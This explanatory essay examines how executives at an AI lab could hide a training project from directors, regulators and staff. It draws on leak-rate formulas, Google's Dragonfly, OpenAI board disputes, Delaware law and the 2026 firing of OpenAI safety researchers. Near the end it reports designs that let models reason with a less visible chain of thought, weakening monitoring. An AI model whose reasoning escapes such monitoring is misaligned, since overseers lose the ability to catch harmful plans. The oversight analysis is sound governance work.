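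Automation would also produce many more jobs. A researcher might start five experiments in a day, while a few hundred AI agents could start thousands, perhaps all under the account of the one person who supervises them. The name on each job would then reveal much less. If the agents also review one another's code, the repository would still record every change, but possibly no human would have read the changes.

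Automated research leaves more of a written record than human research, because an AI agent needs instructions, while two researchers can agree on a plan in conversation and write nothing down. If the lab keeps the instructions and the agent's replies, it would have a detailed account of what somebody asked for and when. This could be better evidence of purpose than anything in the scheduler, provided someone outside the project is allowed to read it.

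Finally, better training methods shrink the trace. If they keep improving about threefold a year, the historical rate, then in a little under six years a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24, the size of the small run. At the ninefold rate that Stix and colleagues assume, it would take less than three years. Labs are also adding chips, so the same job takes up a smaller share of what they have. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued and methods improved only at the historical rate, then in about two and a half years today's large run would take the same share of the lab's chip time as the small one does now.

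These calculations are for someone who starts from nothing and wants to match today's models. By the time they finish, the lab's newest public models will presumably have improved, so the hidden one might no longer be impressive. But an insider who can copy the lab's best existing model and train it further doesn't have to wait, because the lab has already done the expensive training run openly.

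## How many people must keep a hidden project secret

Machine records can expose a hidden training run only if someone reads them. The people working on the project already know about it, and any of them could tell a director, a regulator or a journalist. A secret is therefore harder to keep when more people know it, and a short formula gives a rough idea of how much harder.

### The survival formula

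Suppose N people know about a project, and each has the same probability p of leaking it in any given year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. The chance that all N people stay silent for t years is:

(1 − p)^(N × t)

Assume that p, each person's yearly chance of revealing the secret, is 2% and that the project takes half a year. If all 1,200 technical staff at the invented company know about the project, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98^600, or about 0.0005%. With 30 people the chance is 74%, and with five it is 95%.

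This formula depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. At 2%, a secret has an even chance of lasting about 34 person-years, such as 69 people for six months or ten people for nearly three and a half years.

Automation matters because it reduces the number of people who must keep the secret. If AI agents did the work of the 1,200 staff and 30 people supervised them, a secret that would almost certainly have leaked would probably be kept. If the agents also worked faster, t would shrink too. AI might even lower p. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo imagines a lab's security team using AI to monitor the network and identify employees who might be leaking.

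The 2% is a guess, and the results for large groups depend heavily on it:

| Yearly chance that each person leaks | 1,200 people | 30 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 0.0005% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | Practically zero | 21% | 77% |

A group of five will probably keep the secret for half a year at any of these rates. A group of 1,200 has anywhere from almost no chance to a reasonable one, depending on the rate.

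### Grimes's estimate of the leak rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the leak rate p from real cases to find out whether huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay secret for long. He took three scandals that insiders had exposed and noted how long each had lasted and the largest number of people who might have known. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that.

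| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee, a US government study that left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

All three rates are far below 2%. Even at the highest of them, the simple formula implies that 1,200 people would have an 86% chance of keeping a secret for half a year.

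Grimes's own formula instead calculates the chance that at least one person leaks within a year, then uses that chance as the yearly rate of exposure. The rate can therefore never exceed one a year, however many people know. With 1,200 people and a p of 2%, his formula gives the secret a 61% chance of lasting six months, which is hard to believe. The two formulas give similar answers only when leaks are rare, as they are at his estimated rates.

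Grimes's original equation also failed when the number of people changed. Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that one graph showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes fixed the equation in a *Correction* (2016). His main conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. A lab could easily make the same mistake. If an executive cuts a secret project from 300 people to 30, the cut doesn't undo the risk from the earlier months, and the 270 who left still know about the project.

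A more serious criticism is that all three secrets came out. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can estimate how often secrets fail without knowing how many have held. Suppose 100 companies each start a secret project, ten leak within a year and the other 90 never do. A researcher who could study only the ten would conclude that such secrets last less than a year. Grimes accepts that his choice of cases may make p too high.

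But Grimes also counted far too many people, which makes p too low. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff, while Robbins thinks the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the estimated rate would be about 100 times higher, at 0.04%. Grimes thinks his generous head counts outweigh the bias from using exposed secrets. He may be right, but three cases with guessed head counts aren't enough to tell. Hagen himself agrees that a larger group is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal.

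### Why one person's silence depends on another's

Both formulas assume that each person decides independently. Grimes suggested in his first paper that future models could include how people influence one another, but he kept the assumption in a later version of his model, presented in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it, according to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*. Colleagues on a secret project tend to face the same risks in exposing it, because they have the same employer, similar contracts and the same legal protection. Anything that changes one person's willingness to talk will therefore probably change everyone's.

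A resignation can make the remaining team members more likely to talk. They learn that someone they respect thought the project was bad enough to quit over, and they may have been wondering whether they were the only one with doubts. If the resignation raised p, each person's yearly chance of talking, from 2% to 10% in a team of 30, the chance of keeping the secret for another half year would fall from 74% to 21%.

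Fear has the opposite effect. Suppose staff at nine labs out of ten are so afraid of an investigation that nobody leaks, while each person at the tenth has a 20% chance of leaking in a year. The average chance per person is still 2% a year, but a secret has about a 90% chance of lasting six months whether 30 or 1,200 people share it, because it is safe at nine labs and almost certain to come out at the tenth.

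In this example, telling more people about the project hardly helps, because a single threat that can silence 30 employees can probably silence 1,200. A large group is a much better safeguard if its members have different things to fear, for example because some work for a cloud supplier or an outside auditor.

### Dragonfly

Google's Dragonfly was a planned search engine for China that would censor results about subjects such as human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Several people who worked on it later described how the company kept it secret, which makes it a useful case. Much of what the public knows comes from The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which relies on four of them. Three were still at Google and spoke anonymously. The fourth, Yonatan Zunger, had been a leading engineer there for 14 years. Google declined to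 answer questions for the article.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a handful of other executives began discussing a censored search engine for China in 2016. Engineers joined in early 2017. Google then kept the project secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept published *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* on 1 August 2018.

By then Google had briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees on Dragonfly. Pichai later told Congress that over 100 people had been working on it at one point, according to 9to5Google. Both figures could be right, since Google may have briefed people who never worked on the project, and the team may have changed over time.

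Dragonfly was unusually secretive even for Google. Two sources told The Intercept that leaders often discussed it only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. Managers warned some staff that they could lose their jobs for mentioning it to colleagues outside the project. Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, also kept the project's teams apart. Zunger said the teams were discouraged from talking to one another, even about technical problems, except through Beaumont's own team. People working on a confidential project at Google normally communicated openly with one another.

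Staff were also forbidden to discuss the China plan directly with Pichai, the company's founders or its legal chief. Beaumont had told them that co-founder Sergey Brin wanted to return to China. After the leak, Brin told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly. Two of the sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them, which the ban would have kept staff from finding out.

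### Google's privacy and security reviewers

Google gave its reviewers some access to Dragonfly. Legal, privacy and security teams must review every new Google product, and in January 2017 the company assigned Zunger to write the privacy review. He and the other privacy and security staff on the project, six to eight people in all, knew what Dragonfly was for.

The reviewers had trouble getting their questions answered and their conclusions heard. Zunger said that when Beaumont learned what they planned to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Beaumont and other executives then shut privacy and security staff out of key meetings, the four sources said. The reviewers still wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, which warned that China would expect Google to work as part of its system of policing and surveillance, and that the company might have no legal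 way to refuse.

Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. When it finally took place in late June 2017, nobody told him or the security staff. He believed this was deliberate. He had already decided to take a job elsewhere, and he doesn't know what happened to the report.

Google also kept one important activity from its privacy team. It owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory where visitors could search the internet. Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of these visitors' search queries and used them to build a list of thousands of websites to block. Google's rules required privacy staff to review this, but they learned of it from the press, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

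Reviewers inside a secret project can understand its purpose and still miss the part they would object to most. They can also find a serious problem but have no way to tell the people who could stop it.

### What Dragonfly suggests about the leak rate

If 300 people knew about Dragonfly for a year and a half, they kept the secret for 450 person-years. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking per year, the secret would have had about a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. With only 100 people, the chance would have been about 5%. One leak in 450 person-years suggests a rate nearer 0.2%. At that rate, a secret shared by the invented company's entire technical staff would have a 30% chance of lasting six months.

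This estimate also comes from a secret that came out, and it is only one case. But it is a reason not to assume that hundreds of employees will soon leak a secret. Many of those at Google had moral objections to the project, yet the public didn't hear of it for 18 months. Zunger's departure didn't lead to a quick leak either. The first article appeared more than a year after the meeting he missed.

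Many Google staff faced the threat of dismissal, which may partly explain why they spoke much less freely about Dragonfly, the company's Chinese search engine project, before the first article about it appeared. Several new sources then confirmed the story to Reuters, Bloomberg, the *New York Times* and other news organizations, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). One employee wrote on an internal forum that they had asked to leave the project and that a teammate had decided to quit the company, largely because of Dragonfly. As many as 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work, according to Meyer's *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine Are Just Doing As* (2018).

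After the leak, Google managers cut off access to documents about Dragonfly and restored it one document at a time. In September an employee posted a memo about the project on an internal mailing list for ethical concerns. The memo soon disappeared, and human resources staff contacted people who had opened or saved it, according to The Intercept (2018). This could easily frighten people who had only been curious. According to the memo, engineers on the project had quickly hidden their code after the leak, so employees had less evidence for checking the newspaper reports themselves.

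### Leaks of existence and leaks of proof

More people can leak that a project exists than can leak proof of what it does, so the formula produces very different results for the two kinds of leak.

Suppose 300 people at a lab know a project's codename, but only ten have seen the test results that show its purpose. If each person has a 2% chance per year of leaking what they know, the project's existence has a 5% chance of staying secret for half a year, and the test results have a 90% chance. The real gap is probably wider. Someone can reveal a codename in a sentence, but proving what the project does would usually require copying documents, which is riskier and easier to trace.

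Knowing that a project exists still helps a board, because directors might not otherwise know to ask about it. They can then demand to see its budget and insist on speaking to the people who work on it, but they have to decide whether to believe the answers. In October 2018 Pichai described Dragonfly as an experiment that Google might never launch, though staff had been told to have it ready between January and April 2019, or sooner. A director who knew only that the project existed couldn't have told which account was right.

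The 265.com leak was more specific, and people inside Google could act on it. The privacy team knew which data the engineers had used and which company procedure they had broken. Its members confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. Without it, they could not make the search results accurate enough, and the company moved several groups of engineers to other work. Two sources said this effectively ended Dragonfly. Public pressure probably helped too, since human rights groups, US senators and the vice president had criticized the project by then.

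Specific claims may achieve little if nobody can verify them. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress got involved, but not much happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information, but the surveillance still did not become an acknowledged fact. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he brought proof. Grimes's model counts any leak as the end of a secret, so it would treat Klein's allegation and Snowden's documents as equivalent.

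Google employees objected to developing AI for military drones at all, so they didn't need to uncover a hidden purpose in Project Maven. Their revolt led Google to cancel the contract. OpenAI's Strawberry is closer to what an overseer of an AI lab would face. The press learned of the project before OpenAI released o1, but a regulator couldn't have determined from a codename and a general description of better reasoning how capable the model was or whether it was dangerous. The regulator would have needed test results or permission to test the model.

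A regulator can ask questions on the basis of a rumour, but will usually need firmer evidence before ordering a company to stop. At a lab, that evidence might be the results of a hacking test, the instructions someone gave to AI agents, or a copy of the training data. In the example, ten people could supply it, but some of them would be the executives who ordered the project. If four are, only six people might expose it, and the chance that the proof stays secret for half a year rises to 94%.

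## What a lab's board can learn

A board with good evidence of a hidden project can act quickly, because it can dismiss the chief executive. But most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year, and most of what they know about the company comes from the people they are supposed to oversee.

### How information reaches directors

Directors get most of their information from papers that management writes for each meeting. The chief executive usually sets the agenda with the chair. Details drop out at every stage of drafting, so a 40-page test report on a model might become two pages for the head of research, then one paragraph in the chief executive's update.

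Board committees let a few directors look more closely at one subject, such as accounts or safety, but these directors still depend on papers from the executives in charge of it. Outside auditors are more independent, since they report to the board's audit committee and can compare the company's figures with its invoices. But they check whether the accounts are right, and if finance staff have correctly recorded a secret training run as research computing, there is no error for the auditors to find.

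Directors can also talk to staff, who may mention something that executives left out of the board papers, by oversight or on purpose. Compartments damage this channel most. In an ordinary company, a director who doubts a paper can ask an engineer two levels below the executive who wrote it. If the project is compartmentalized, the engineer needs permission to answer, which may have to come from that same executive. Google cut off a director in this way when it barred staff from discussing Dragonfly with the company's founders, because one of them, Sergey Brin, sat on the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

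A chief executive can limit what the board knows without lying to it, by deciding which projects are important enough to report, who presents them, and whether any director is briefed on the restricted details.

### Rights and duties under Delaware law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations. Under section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, any director may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to a director's job. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

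A director has a legal right to see company records simply to do the job, whereas a shareholder who wants them to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called the director's right "essentially unfettered" but allowed a few exceptions, such as when the director and the company have become adversaries. Commercial secrecy alone would be a weak reason to refuse, because directors must keep the company's secrets anyway. Government secrecy is a stronger reason, since US rules let defence contractors keep directors who lack a security clearance out of classified work.

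In practice, it is hard for directors to know what to ask for, and few would sue their own company over a hunch. A director with no particular project in mind can still request the compute ledger or a list of every model the company stores, but section 220 covers only existing records, and the company may never have made such a list.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. Since the *Caremark* case in 1996, Delaware courts have expected them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and not to ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food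 safety, and the reports never reached it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

The risk of a dangerous model is presumably as central to an AI lab's business as the risk of contamination is to an ice cream maker's. But the board's duty to monitor gives little protection against a chief executive who hides a project. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. A board with a safety committee that read its quarterly reports would probably have met its duty even if management had left a model out of every report.

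### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 a nonprofit board governed OpenAI. Three of its members ran the company: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. The others were outsiders, and much of the public evidence about what they knew comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

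OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an outside director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis, another outside director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him. Toner has no such tie, and she had made the same complaint on a podcast two years earlier.

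Altman may have innocently assumed that a demo as small as ChatGPT didn't need to go to the board. People inside OpenAI reportedly thought of it as a low-key research preview, and Altman's own announcement called it "an early demo", according to the software developer and blogger Willison. Willison also quotes a trial exhibit showing that Altman emailed the board two months earlier about a plan he thought would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, so he did tell directors about some of his strategy. If that is what happened, the board missed the most important launch in the company's history because management had misjudged it.

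The evidence about safety approvals is more troubling, because someone reportedly claimed falsely that a check had been done or wasn't needed. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal panel that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If Murati is right, she could have repeated a false statement to the directors in good faith. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, perhaps about the same episode. An expert witness for Musk said that a board could not accept such conduct, but according to Piedmont Exedra, he was assuming the lawyers would prove their facts.

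Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described two other incidents in her 2025 account of Altman's firing. In late 2022 Altman told the board that the safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting. The outside directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

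Toner caught the first problem by asking for a document instead of accepting an assurance. The board learned of the second by luck, because an employee mentioned it in a hallway. If GPT-4 had been strictly compartmentalized, that employee would have broken the rules by speaking.

In 2023 Sutskever, who had spent months collecting evidence, approached Toner with his concerns. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, he wrote the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner testified that the cause was a pattern that included "resistance of board oversight", rather than any single thing. The directors had shown the staff almost none of the evidence that convinced them, and staff threatened to leave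 in large numbers. Sutskever changed his mind, saying he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, and Altman returned within days.

Altman denies that he was dishonest, and in court he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). OpenAI's side also points to the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of the firing, which the company commissioned. WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct didn't require his removal and that worries about product safety hadn't caused the decision. Bret Taylor, the board's current chair, testified that Altman has been "forthright with me and the other board members"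 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

There is strong evidence that the outside directors didn't know about the ChatGPT launch, because several of them agree and Altman's side has offered little to contradict them. The approvals are harder to judge, since the public knows of them mainly from Murati's testimony and Hagey's reporting. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI hid an entire model from its board, and Toner rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors, according to Fortune (2024). But a board that didn't know about the launch of a public product would be even less likely to hear about a model used only inside the company.

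### The Aschenbrenner memo

The Indian Express reports that even before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI employees told both senior leaders and directors that the company's security was poor, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further after the GPT-4 intrusion and sent directors his memo on Chinese espionage.

*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the account Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast in 2024. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. The main official reason was that he had leaked information by sending a brainstorming document to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything confidential, and that OpenAI could point only to a line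 about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which was already public. The company also said he had not been forthcoming during its investigation. But he says the company told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of just warning him.

OpenAI disputes this. In July 2024 a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because his best evidence is a remark he says he heard in private.

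Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissal, the reported warning is a problem for the board. Directors may know that a break-in happened without knowing that their own researchers think the next one will be easy. A company that disciplines someone for telling directors this is treating its board as outsiders. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI later fired safety researchers on that ground. Those researchers have also written to the board.

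### Present arrangements at four companies

No published rule at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta appears to entitle directors to a regular list of all models and projects. A director could demand such a list if one exists, but the information they routinely get is narrower.

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member until that September, when it became a committee of outside directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit, while a separate board took charge of the for-profit company. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that Kolter could attend the for-profit board's meetings and see the safety information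 its directors receive. So he should know as much about safety as those directors do, but if management leaves a model out of their papers, he won't see it either. The committee's published powers also focus on releases, but the most worrying project might be one OpenAI never intends to release.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. This stops a chief executive from filling the board with friends, but the directors the Trust picks still read the same papers as the other directors. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy required management to send test reports to the board and the Trust before deploying certain models. These reports would help directors judge models that management had chosen to test and declare, but wouldn't help them find out about any others.

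Google DeepMind has no independent board, and its internal safety councils consist of employees. The outside directors sit on Alphabet's board, which also oversees a search engine, YouTube, a cloud business and Waymo. A project that would take up half a board meeting at OpenAI might get one line in Alphabet's board papers, even if no one is trying to hide it.

Meta's directors have less power over their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace them. But Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, is a useful precedent. It required a board committee on privacy and an outside assessor who reports to that committee every quarter, so directors get evidence that doesn't go through Zuckerberg first. The settlement covers users' data, and Meta has no known equivalent for its AI models.

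### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on "internal controls, audits and board oversight" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Each also promised to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" (accord text in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The committee receives reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

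This could improve on a committee that hears only from executives. The promise to monitor also covers models still in training, so a lab couldn't exclude a model just because it had no plans to release it. But the control teams and auditors can report only on the models they know about, and the companies didn't promise to give anyone a complete list. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. A chief executive could direct an honest auditor to nine of ten models, and the committee would receive accurate reports on those nine and none on the tenth.

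### Questions that could expose an unreported project

A director who asks the chief executive whether the board knows about everything important will probably hear that it does. She would do better to put narrower questions to different people and compare their answers:

1. **To the engineers who run the chips:** Which jobs and projects used more than 100,000 GPU-hours last quarter, and which model was each one for? How much computing has no named model or purpose?
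2. **To the finance chief:** Do the chip invoices match the total in the compute ledger, and who can explain the difference?
3. **To the storage administrators:** How many sets of model weights do you hold, and how many of them are missing from the list management gave the board?
4. **To the head of security:** How many compartments exist, who approves entry to each, and which have no safety tester or director inside?
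5. **To the safety testers:** Has anyone refused you access to a model, or given you one without telling you where it came from? Which model scored highest on your hacking tests, and has the board heard of it?
6. **To whoever keeps the approvals:** Can you show me the signed safety review for each model that employees are using?
7. **To the chief executive, in writing:** Is there any model or project that you have told staff not to discuss with directors?

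The director needs complete answers to the first and third questions, because a sample would probably miss a single hidden project. A lab with 100,000 chips has about 219 million GPU-hours in a quarter, enough for up to 2,190 jobs of 100,000 GPU-hours each. If one of those jobs were secret and she checked 50 at random, she would have about a 2% chance of finding it. A program could check all 2,190 against a list of known models in seconds, leaving her only the ones that didn't match. She should also ask for totals by project and by the person responsible, since someone could split a run of 694,000 GPU-hours into seven jobs, each just below the threshold.

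Some gaps in the answers may have innocent explanations, such as an abandoned experiment that nobody labeled. But if an administrator reports 41 sets of weights, management has listed 40, and the head of security tells the director she isn't cleared to ask about the other one, she has good reason to put the discrepancy on the board's agenda.

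## What staff can learn and report

The engineers, administrators and testers who could answer a director's questions can also act on their own. They can refuse to do the work, resign, or report it to someone with the power to stop it, but they can object only to what they know about. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that labs listen to such objections partly because they fear losing staff they need. He also expects events to move too fast for governments to be the only check.

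### What one fragment can tell

Suppose a manager at the invented company asks an engineer to stop a hacking model from refusing dangerous requests. This may be perfectly innocent, since testers need such a version to find out what the model could do in the wrong hands. Say that one such request in 50 belongs to a project that executives are hiding. The engineer then notices something odd, such as an instruction to leave the model off the usual list. If every hidden project produces an oddity like this, but so does one legitimate project in five, the chance that hers is hidden rises from 2% to about 9%:

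0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 9%

Suppose two colleagues in other compartments have each noticed a different, equally telling oddity in the same project. If the three could compare notes, and their observations were independent, the chance would be about 72%. Real oddities often share a cause, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 9%.

Compartment rules forbid that conversation, so each of the three has only a 9% suspicion. Few people would risk their job over that, and if everyone in this position reported it, about 10 in 11 reports would be false alarms. Asking around doesn't help much, because a refusal to answer proves nothing and the question itself may break the rules.

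### Risk reports for staff

A lab can make up for some of this by telling its staff about the company's work as a whole. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a risk report every three to six months. The report covers what the company's models can do, what safeguards they have, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes a redacted version. It promises to give all "regular-clearance" staff a version with minimal redactions, and to give at least 200 employees the unredacted final report.

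The mention of clearance suggests Anthropic also compartmentalizes its secrets. In a non-binding plan from 2024, Anthropic (2026) described several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and compartments by asset type.

The policy sets a minimum number of readers for the full report but no rule for choosing them. An executive who wanted to hide a model would prefer 200 readers who had never heard of it. The most useful reader would be someone from inside the compartment, who could see that a model she had worked on was missing. Even she might not know whether it should have been included, because the report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings or from automated research. A version of an existing model with its safeguards removed,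 which one person uses for hacking, might not qualify.

Sharing the full report also makes a leak more likely. If each of the 200 readers had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 98%. At the 0.2% rate that Dragonfly suggests, it would be about 33%.

Anthropic asks staff for feedback on each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must pass that feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An engineer's objection can therefore reach directors along with the executives' conclusions, though it goes through the chief executive first.

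Staff can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board hears about all reports every quarter, substantiated or not. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which suits someone with only a slight suspicion much better than making a formal accusation.

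GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside review of the policy version that introduced risk reports, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Well-informed staff who read the reports reduce this problem if they feel able to say when one is wrong.

OpenAI's arrangement has been narrower. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and the internal safety panel's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can only ask about models they know exist, and the limits are most likely to apply to tightly held projects.

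### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff will use these channels only if they think doing so is safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why.

The dispute began with a safety technique. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Humans or other models can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper with co-authors from several labs that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. The Wall Street Journal reported that by the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down.

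Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a draft proposal asking companies not to build models this way. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

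On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

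The researchers say they were given different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI reportedly gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

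Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they add that they had no motive to leak the Astra story, because it undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

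OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied that it fired the researchers for raising concerns, but did not say what the breach was.

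A company spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Her answers suggest that the reasons in the table are incomplete, which is consistent with either account. Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and varied and were given in simultaneous meetings. But a single investigation that found three separate breaches might also lead to simultaneous meetings. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi is also skeptical of OpenAI, but accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining more.

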